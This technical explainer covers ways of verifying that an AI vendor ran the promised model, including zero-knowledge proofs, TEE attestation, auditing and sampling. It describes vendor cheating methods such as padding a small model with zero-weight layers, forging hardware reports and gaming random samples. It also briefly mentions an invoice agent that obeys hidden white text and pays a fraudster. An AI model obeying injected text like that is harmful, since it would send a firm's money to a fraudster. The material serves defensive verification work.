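If the vendor commits to a model that is cheaper to run and tells the firm that the commitment belongs to the audited one, every proof will still pass. The proofs show only that each reply came from the committed model, so someone has to check separately that this is the model that was audited.

An auditor with the weights can do this in a few steps.

1. The auditor repeats the conversion from the original model to the integer version that the proofs use, and runs the tests on the integer version.
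2. The vendor hands over the random values that it mixed into the commitment to hide the weights. Without them, the auditor couldn't recompute the commitment from the weights.
3. The auditor recomputes the commitment and publishes it, signed, alongside the findings. A public log makes it harder for the vendor to show different customers different commitments.
4. The firm takes the commitment from the auditor's report and ignores any that the vendor sends.

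An auditor who can only query the model never handles the weights, so cannot take these steps. The vendor could instead prove each answer it gives during the audit, which would tie the test results to the commitment without revealing the weights. Xia and colleagues describe a similar system, zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations it covers took 131 seconds to prove on one 512-token input. That is slow for a large test suite, but the vendor would need to prove the results only once per version.

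### A large model with nothing in it

If the firm knows the model's architecture but has no auditor's commitment, a valid proof does not establish that a model of the advertised size wrote the reply, even though the verifier checks the number and size of the layers. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a vendor can pad a small model with weights that do nothing, declare the larger size, and answer customers with the small model alone.

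They pad a model in two ways. The first is to add layers. Each part of a transformer layer calculates a change and adds it to its input, so if a new layer's weights are all zero, the change is zero and the input passes through unchanged.

The second makes each layer wider by storing every number twice. For example, the activations (3, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The doubled version (3, 1, 3, 1) has the same mean and standard deviation, so normalising it gives two copies of the original result. The vendor arranges the weights so that the copies never affect each other, and the last layer uses only one of them. The scores for the next token are then exactly the same as the small model's.

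Gong and colleagues started with a small GPT-2-style model and declared that it had twice as many layers as it did, each twice as wide. They made the proofs with zkGPT, an existing system, and compared the result with a model that really was the declared size.

| | Small model, honestly declared | Small model, padded | Honest large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read a prompt | 1× | 1× | 2.4× |
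| Time to write a token | 1× | 1× | 3.1× |
| Time to make a proof | 1× | 4.81× | 4.74× |
| Proof size | 45.6 KB | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

The tests used tiny models and 64-token prompts on a desktop processor. But the padding relies on algebra that holds at any size, so the results should carry over to larger models. One older way of encoding word positions prevents the widening, but a vendor can still add empty layers.

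None of this violates soundness, because the vendor's claim is true. The vendor claims only to know weights that match the commitment and turn the prompt into the reply. The padded weights match the commitment, and a full run through all the declared layers would give the same reply. The claim doesn't cover how much work the vendor did or whether the extra weights serve any purpose. People in the industry have missed this distinction. Gong and colleagues quote glossaries from the cryptocurrency companies Ledger and CoinGecko that list the model's size among the details such a proof certifies.

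The cheat pays only if proofs are rare, because the padded model is as expensive to prove as a real large one. Suppose writing a reply honestly costs one unit and proving it costs 72, roughly FlashProve's overhead. The small model saves about two-thirds of a unit per reply:

- If the vendor proves every reply, it saves 0.68 ÷ 73, or about 0.9% of its costs.
- If it proves one reply in a thousand, it saves 0.68 ÷ 1.072, or about 63%.

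Gong and colleagues assume occasional proofs, which is also how a vendor would probably use them at today's prices.

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper still doubted that vendors have much reason to do this. Customers often judge a model by its answers, so a large exaggeration may become obvious, while a small one saves little. That seems right for the invoice firm, which cares whether the agent reads invoices correctly, not how many parameters it has. It is less convincing for a regulator that uses proofs to account for computing time. With the models in this experiment, a company could generate its replies in about a third of the time the declared model would need and use the rest for undeclared work.

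### Remedies for hollow models

One possible fix is to make the vendor prove that none of its weight matrices is all zeros. Gong and colleagues expect this to take a lot of computation and to fail anyway, because a vendor could find other weights that do nothing. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, for instance, cancel exactly even though every weight is nonzero. Auditors could also send difficult prompts or switch off parts of the model to see whether the answers change, which would make cheating riskier but not rule it out.

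Gong and colleagues also suggest running the model in a TEE. If the attested program runs every declared layer, the chip has to multiply the zeros and the vendor loses its saving, but the customer would still get a small model's answers.

The firm's best remedy is to tie the commitment to an audited model. Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights or a known reference from their attack, because the vendor then cannot choose what it commits to. An auditor with the weights would quickly notice layers full of zeros, and could look for subtler padding by removing layers one at a time. Even if the auditor missed the padding, the accuracy figures in the audit report would still apply to the model that reads the firm's invoices. A regulator that cares about size or computing time would need the auditor to check for padding.

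### Bugs in the verifier

Forging a hardware report with an interposer takes equipment and access to a server, while exploiting a bug in a proof system may take only a computer, and anyone who learns of the bug can exploit it. The firm also can't inspect the hidden weights for problems.

If the bug is only in the verifier program, the firm can find the false proofs by running its stored proofs through the corrected program. It can't detect a forged hardware report by rechecking it, because the report's signature comes from a genuine key. But if the designers left out a check entirely, such as the one that limits the size of Sable's sum of squares, the stored proofs may not contain the information needed for that check. The vendor would then have to produce new proofs.

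The mathematics behind these systems is long enough that mistakes can go unnoticed. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that the guarantees of the company's VEIL protocol depend on about 30 pages of delicate arguments that had not been peer reviewed. Succinct wanted a machine-checked version, even though writing one often takes experts ten times as long as writing the proof by hand.

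A computer can check that a proof follows from its premises, but somebody still has to make sure that it proves the right thing. A program that provably meets a wrong specification may still do the wrong thing. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined CLEVER, a collection of programming problems, each with a formal specification in Lean. It judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong, although CLEVER's creators had accepted them all.

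The verification may also cover less than its description suggests. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the verification of SP1, a zkVM made by Succinct. The announcement used the word "correctness", but the work established only the soundness of certain processor instructions. It assumed that memory behaved consistently, that certain lookup tables were right, and that the machinery joining separately proved parts worked. The last assumption leaves a serious gap, because if that machinery were faulty, a cheat could combine valid proofs of parts that don't belong together, much as a vendor could prove each layer of a model on numbers it chose itself.

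The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, but Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was sound. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. FlashProve's Lean proofs are public, so anyone can recheck them in a repaired version.

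Another gap in FlashProve is that the Lean proofs Pogorelec describes cover the slow verifier, while people use the fast one. The fast verifier has matched the slow one only on test proofs, and an attacker would look for a proof that the tests didn't include. The firm could use the fast verifier every day and also run the slow one when a payment is large or disputed. The remaining risk is that the Lean theorem and the paper don't quite match, so the team supplies an interactive visualiser to help people compare them.

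This gap may narrow soon. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. The processor runs compiled code, so the same approach could in principle cover a fast verifier. The firm should still get its verifier from someone other than the vendor, because the vendor could replace a verified program with a different one.

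### The five claims

| Claim | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Which weights | Yes, if the measurement includes them and nobody has tampered with the chip | Yes, if the commitment comes from a trusted source |
| Which code | Yes, for any program that the TEE measures, including tools | Only for the model calculation and, in some systems, the system prompt and sampling |
| This input gave this output | Yes, if the attested code works properly and signs both | Yes, if the proof covers the full input and every token of the reply |
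| Privacy | Yes, if the TEE is secure and the code leaks nothing | No, because the vendor reads the prompt |
| Good behaviour | No | No |

The blogger Grace Kind divides verifiable inference into four guarantees: the right input, the right settings, the right model and an unaltered output. A good enough proof can provide all four for a single model call. These guarantees don't cover privacy, the agent's tools or good behaviour, so proofs do little to help the invoice firm with those.

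If the audited model obeys hidden white text in an invoice and pays a fraudster, the vendor can still supply a valid hardware report and a valid proof for that payment. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Nobody has a complete specification of which invoices a model should pay, so the vendor can't prove that a payment was correct.

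The vendor can prove a measurement of a model's behaviour. Uddin and colleagues did this for a model that scores mortgage applications, proving the gap between two groups' approval rates on 32,768 real applications with 32 separate proofs. The proven gap was within 0.0029 of the true figure. They also found that a placeholder code in the data, which looked like an extreme value, had distorted the fairness figure. A proof of the distorted figure would have been valid but misleading, so they had to correct the data to get a meaningful result.

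An invoice vendor could likewise prove that its model rejected 990 of an auditor's 1,000 forged invoices. The firm would know the score without trusting the vendor's arithmetic, but it wouldn't know whether any of the auditor's forgeries used white text.

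## Combining attestation with proofs

A TEE can keep the firm's invoices private, and a proof can still be trusted even if someone has stolen a chip's signing key, so it makes sense to combine them. But "TEE plus zkML" can mean several designs that protect against different failures.

| Design | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware reports for every call, proofs for a random sample | A broken TEE, if the vendor cheats often | A broken TEE, if the vendor cheats once |
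| A prover inside a TEE | A broken TEE, as far as the replies are concerned | A broken TEE, as far as privacy is concerned |
| A small TEE that checks an untrusted GPU | A faulty or dishonest GPU | A broken TEE on the processor |
| A proof that a hardware report is valid | Nothing beyond what the report survives | A forged report |
| A level of evidence that depends on the stakes | Whatever the chosen level survives | A payment with too low a risk score |

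### Proving a random sample

Suppose the vendor sends a hardware report with every call and a proof with one call in 1,000. It has also extracted a chip's signing key, so its reports mean nothing, and it answers 1% of calls with a cheaper model. The chance that a particular call uses the cheaper model and also falls in the sample is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The chance of catching the vendor at least once in *n* calls is therefore

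1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This comes to about 63% after 100,000 calls and 95% after 300,000. If a proof takes 72 times as much computing as the call, as with FlashProve, the sample adds about 7% to the vendor's costs.

These figures depend on four conditions:

- **The vendor commits to every call before anyone draws the sample.** It could put each day's inputs and replies in a Merkle tree and publish the root. Without this, it could rerun the sampled calls on the audited model and submit those replies instead.
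- **Customers check that their own calls are in the tree.** Otherwise, the vendor could leave out the calls it cheated on.
- **The vendor can't predict or influence the sample.** If a hash of the root determined the sample, the vendor could add dummy entries until the sample missed every swapped call. A sample of 100 calls has a 37% chance of missing them all, so the vendor would need fewer than three attempts on average. The firm should instead supply a random number after the vendor publishes the root.
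- **A missing proof counts as a failed one.**

MIRI's monitoring plan, which samples committed records in the same way, prefers reruns but keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an option in case they mature.

Sampling works much better for a large service than for the invoice firm. At 2,000 calls a month, the firm would need more than 12 years to make 300,000 calls. A vendor with 150 customers of this size would handle that many in a month, but pooling the calls helps only if the vendor cheats all the customers. If it cheats only this firm, on 20 calls, the chance that any of them falls in the sample is 2%. The firm would do better to have every payment proved, since each proof costs only a few cents.

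Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. *AZR* (Virani, 2026) requires operators to post a deposit larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. At one proof per 1,000 calls, the deposit has to be over 1,000 times the gain. If a cheaper model saves half a cent per call, a deposit of just over $5 is enough, but deterring the theft of a $4,200 payment would take more than $4.2 million.

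### A prover inside a TEE

The vendor ordinarily has to read an invoice to prove what the model did with it. If the model and the prover both run inside a TEE, the firm can get a proof while keeping the invoice private from the vendor. An outside auditor can also check the proof without seeing the invoice if the proof refers to a commitment to the invoice instead of its text.

If someone then breaks the TEE, the firm loses its privacy, but the vendor still can't prove a false reply. If the proof system has a flaw, the hardware report still gives some evidence about the reply. This is the strongest and most expensive of the five designs for a single payment.

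The TEE would probably slow the prover more than it slows ordinary serving. FlashProve has to stream its 200 GB of weights to the GPU for each batch. At the copying speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, one pass over the weights would take 57 seconds in confidential mode instead of 4. That would add about a quarter to the 221 seconds FlashProve takes for 24 requests. This estimate is rough because the two measurements come from different GPUs and the prover might do other work while it waits.

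### A small TEE that checks the GPU

Running the whole model in a TEE at GPU speed requires a GPU with a confidential mode. VeriAttn, the system in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, works with any GPU and doesn't assume its results are correct. The GPU does the heavy calculation in the model's attention step, and a TEE on the CPU checks the results, which takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

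The check for matrix products uses a secret random vector. Take the matrices from the sumcheck example, where A times B gives C, and let the secret vector be (1, 2):

B × (1, 2) = (17, 23)

A × (17, 23) = (63, 143)

C × (1, 2) = (63, 143)

The two results match. If the GPU changes the 43 in C to 44, the last line becomes (63, 144) and the check fails. The TEE only multiplies matrices by vectors. VeriAttn draws the vector from a normal distribution and allows for a small rounding error.

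Softmax also needs exponentials. VeriAttn checks these using the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. For scores of 1 and 2, the GPU should return e¹ and e². The TEE picks secret whole numbers, say 3 and 1, raises the two outputs to those powers, multiplies them and takes the logarithm. The result should be 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. If the TEE multiplied the outputs without the secret powers, the GPU could double one and halve the other, and the product would stay the same.

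In tests on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn processed a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times faster than an older design in which the TEE and GPU take turns, and 3.1 to 5.2 times faster than a TEE alone. The tests didn't include an ordinary GPU with no checks, so they don't measure how much time the checks add. VeriAttn was also about 100 times faster than zkLLM, but much faster provers have appeared since then, so its lead over current proofs is probably much smaller.

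The checks caught all 4,000 sets of errors that the researchers introduced and raised no false alarms in 4,000 honest runs. But the errors were changes of at least 1% to randomly chosen numbers. An attacker who knew the tolerance would make smaller changes in more effective places.

VeriAttn suits a service whose GPUs have no confidential mode, but it doesn't suit the invoice firm very well. The GPU processes the invoice in plaintext, so the firm gets no privacy. The checks also depend on the TEE keeping its random numbers secret. An attacker who read them from memory, as the DDRop researchers did with other data, could design errors that pass the checks.

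### A proof about a hardware report

Some systems prove a statement about the hardware report instead of the model. They are mostly for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, where every step incurs a fee. Checking a report means following a chain of certificates, so it is cheaper to check it off the blockchain and send the contract a short proof that the report passed. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, provides for a contract that checks proofs of TEE attestation.

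A zero-knowledge proof that an attestation report passes its checks can save money and hide which chip signed the report, but it adds no evidence about the model. A report forged with a stolen key passes every check, so the vendor can produce a valid proof for it too.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

If strong evidence is expensive, a service can reserve it for the requests that matter most. Virani's design gives each request a risk score:

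score = 0.41 × value + 0.29 × distrust + 0.30 × sensitivity

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Value is the money at risk as a share of some maximum, distrust reflects the operator's record, and sensitivity reflects how sensitive the data is. Below 0.30, the customer gets only a hardware report. At 0.30 and above, the operator also commits to a record of the run, which outsiders can dispute. At 0.70 and above, the operator must also supply a zero-knowledge proof.

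With these weights, the size of a payment alone never triggers a proof. The largest possible payment scores 0.41 if the operator has a perfect record and the data is public. If the invoice firm sets its maximum at $5,000, distrust at 0.2 and sensitivity at 0.5, the $4,200 payment scores 0.55, which is also too low to trigger a proof. Virani acknowledges that adding the factors ignores how they interact.

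The middle level may expose the invoice, because outsiders can dispute a run only if they can repeat it, and they need the invoice to do that. Sensitive data raises the score, so it can move an invoice from a level that keeps it private to this one.

Virani built and timed only part of the system, so the results are a mixture of measurements, borrowed figures and projections.

| Result | Where it comes from |
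|---|---|
| 3.5 seconds for a LLaMA-7B request in a TEE | Virani's measurement |
| 210 seconds to prove a run of BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters | An earlier zkML paper |
| 4 hours to prove a run of LLaMA-7B | A projection from the BERT-Base figure |
| 48 minutes until the proof arrives | 20% of the four-hour projection |
| 80% of LLaMA-7B requests answered within 5 seconds | An assumed split of 40% low, 40% medium and 20% high risk |
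| 61% lower blockchain fees than proving everything | A calculation from reference fees and the same split |

Several of the projections are unreliable. Virani says proving time grows with model size to the power 1.4, which would give about 19.5 hours for LLaMA-7B, not the projected four. Both figures are out of date, since zkLLM took about 13 minutes for a model nearly twice as large. The 48 minutes is an average that includes the 80% of requests with no proof, so a customer who needed a proof would wait the full four hours. The fee formula gives a saving of about half. Virani gets 61% by assuming batching lowers the fees, but the paper's own batching formula adds a cost.

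At the top level, the customer receives the reply and hardware report immediately and the proof later. If the firm paid the invoice straight away, it would learn of a failed proof only after the money had gone, so it should wait for the proof. It should also calculate the score itself, because Virani warns that a dishonest party could understate the value or split a large request into small ones. A simpler rule would be to demand a proof for every payment above a fixed amount.

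Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later text of the same draft standard, also calls for stronger security when more is at stake, with tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to diagnosing a patient. It defines three public registries, for agents' identities, customers' feedback and independent checks. A check can be a TEE report, a zkML proof or a rerun by someone who has posted a deposit. The checker records a score from 0 to 100 and can update it, so a proof could later replace an early result from a TEE.

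The standard lets developers decide how much is at stake before each kind of evidence is needed, and it doesn't cover checkers' incentives. The agent's owner or operator requests each check and names the checker, so the invoice firm would have to insist on one it trusts. A commenter on *ERC-8004* in an Ethereum forum raised a more basic concern, that an agent's identity doesn't include its language model. The vendor could therefore swap models without changing the agent's identity.

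So far, people mostly use the weaker evidence. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains by September 1, 2026. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had deployed the registry for independent checks on the three main chains by May 13. That left customer feedback, and the median cost of faking one review was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents. The paper flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts.

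### Cheaper checks

Other methods give up some certainty to avoid the cost of a full proof.

| Method | Reported speed | Main requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled execution traces | Milliseconds instead of minutes | A commitment to the run's internal numbers | Can miss a small change |
| Logit fingerprinting | 22 seconds per token, against 370 for zkLLM | Public weights and a prompt that the provider can't read | Relies on statistics and on that privacy |
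| Optimistic re-execution | No proof unless someone objects | A checker with the weights and inputs | A wait of up to seven days |

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the operator commit to a run's internal numbers in a Merkle tree. The verifier then opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This can expose a substitute model because models that behave differently also differ throughout their internal numbers. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, several ways of faking those numbers failed. The paper recommends the method where repeated queries or penalties make up for its weaker guarantee. The method would suit the firm for catching routine model substitution, but would be less suitable for catching one altered account number.

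*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) introduces logit fingerprinting. The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and arranges for the model to process them separately from the real text. The provider returns the model's scores (logits) at every position, and the customer compares the test tokens' scores with a table that a trusted party made in advance. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the distance measure, while a single step of extra training shifted the scores by at least 471.

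A provider can still skip part of the real prompt. With 128 real tokens and three test tokens, leaving out one token at random goes unnoticed about 98% of the time. Pal and colleagues therefore add a secret signal to every real token and check that it comes through, which limits the provider's chance of skipping a token unnoticed to about 1%. The signal detector is right about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest provider would fail at least one of 128 checks in 72% of runs. Errors within a run are probably correlated, which would lower this figure, but a practical version would still have to tolerate some missed signals.

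Fingerprinting's speed advantage has also shrunk. Fingerprinting is about 15 times faster than zkLLM, but Sable's lead over zkLLM is larger. Fingerprinting can still hide the prompt from the provider without a TEE, as long as the two parties sharing the encrypted calculation don't collude. But it assumes public weights, so it can't be used for the invoice vendor's closed model.

In optimistic re-execution, the operator publishes its result, and anyone can rerun the model and object. If someone objects, the two sides compare their records at the halfway point to find which half contains the disagreement, then repeat this within that half until they reach a single step. This takes 40 rounds for a computation of a trillion steps. A smart contract reruns only that last step to determine who is right. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version in which two competing servers check each other.

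This takes almost no extra work when nobody objects, but it needs exact arithmetic and at least one honest checker who is watching. For a closed model, the checker would have to be someone with the weights, such as the auditor. The seven-day window that Virani describes would be too long for a chat but could work for an invoice that isn't due for a month.

### When both kinds of evidence fail together

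Two checks are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a hardware report and a proof each have a 1% chance of accepting a false reply. If the failures are independent, both accept it one time in 10,000. But if there is also a 0.5% chance that both checks use the same wrong value, they both accept a false reply at least one time in 200.

Such a shared mistake is most likely to concern the model's identity. Suppose the vendor registers a cheaper model under the audited model's name. The TEE loads and hashes the cheaper model, and the hash matches the registry entry. The prover then shows that those weights produced the reply. Both checks pass, even though the audited model did not produce the reply.

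Virani's design has this weakness. One false registry entry is enough to get a swapped model accepted, because the hash in the hardware report and the hash in the proof are both checked against the registry of approved hashes. Virani nevertheless counts the two hashes and the registry as three "independent barriers", and says an attacker would have to break the hardware, find two models with the same hash and tamper with the registry.

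Real systems would probably use two values, a hash of the weights file for the TEE and a commitment to the integer weights for the proof. Someone has to confirm that both describe the same model. A program in a TEE could calculate both and sign the result, but then someone who stole a chip's key could forge that statement, and every later proof would depend on that statement. An auditor with the weights should calculate both values directly.

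Checks that need less computation can also fail when the TEE fails. Pal and colleagues say that fingerprinting inside a TEE reduces the need to trust the chip maker's signature, which may be true for some attacks. But a vendor that forges a report can attach its own encryption key and read the firm's whole request, including the instructions that separate the test tokens from the real ones. It could then run the right model only on the test tokens.

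For optimistic checks, Virani calculates that three checkers, each online 99% of the time, would all be offline once in a million cases. If the TEE and the checkers fail independently, multiplying this by the chance of a broken TEE gives a tiny risk. But a vendor prepared to attack its own hardware might also pay the checkers to stay silent, and the risk would then be as high as with the TEE alone. Virani recommends assuming this higher risk unless there is good reason to think the two failures are unrelated.

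The firm can test for a wrong commitment without relying on the registry. The auditor saves a few long replies from the integer version of the audited model, along with their prompts and random seeds, and doesn't show them to the vendor. The firm later sends the vendor those prompts and seeds and asks for proofs. An integer model always gives the same reply to the same prompt and seed, so a vendor that committed to a different model almost certainly couldn't prove that it produced the auditor's replies, even if the vendor recognised the test.
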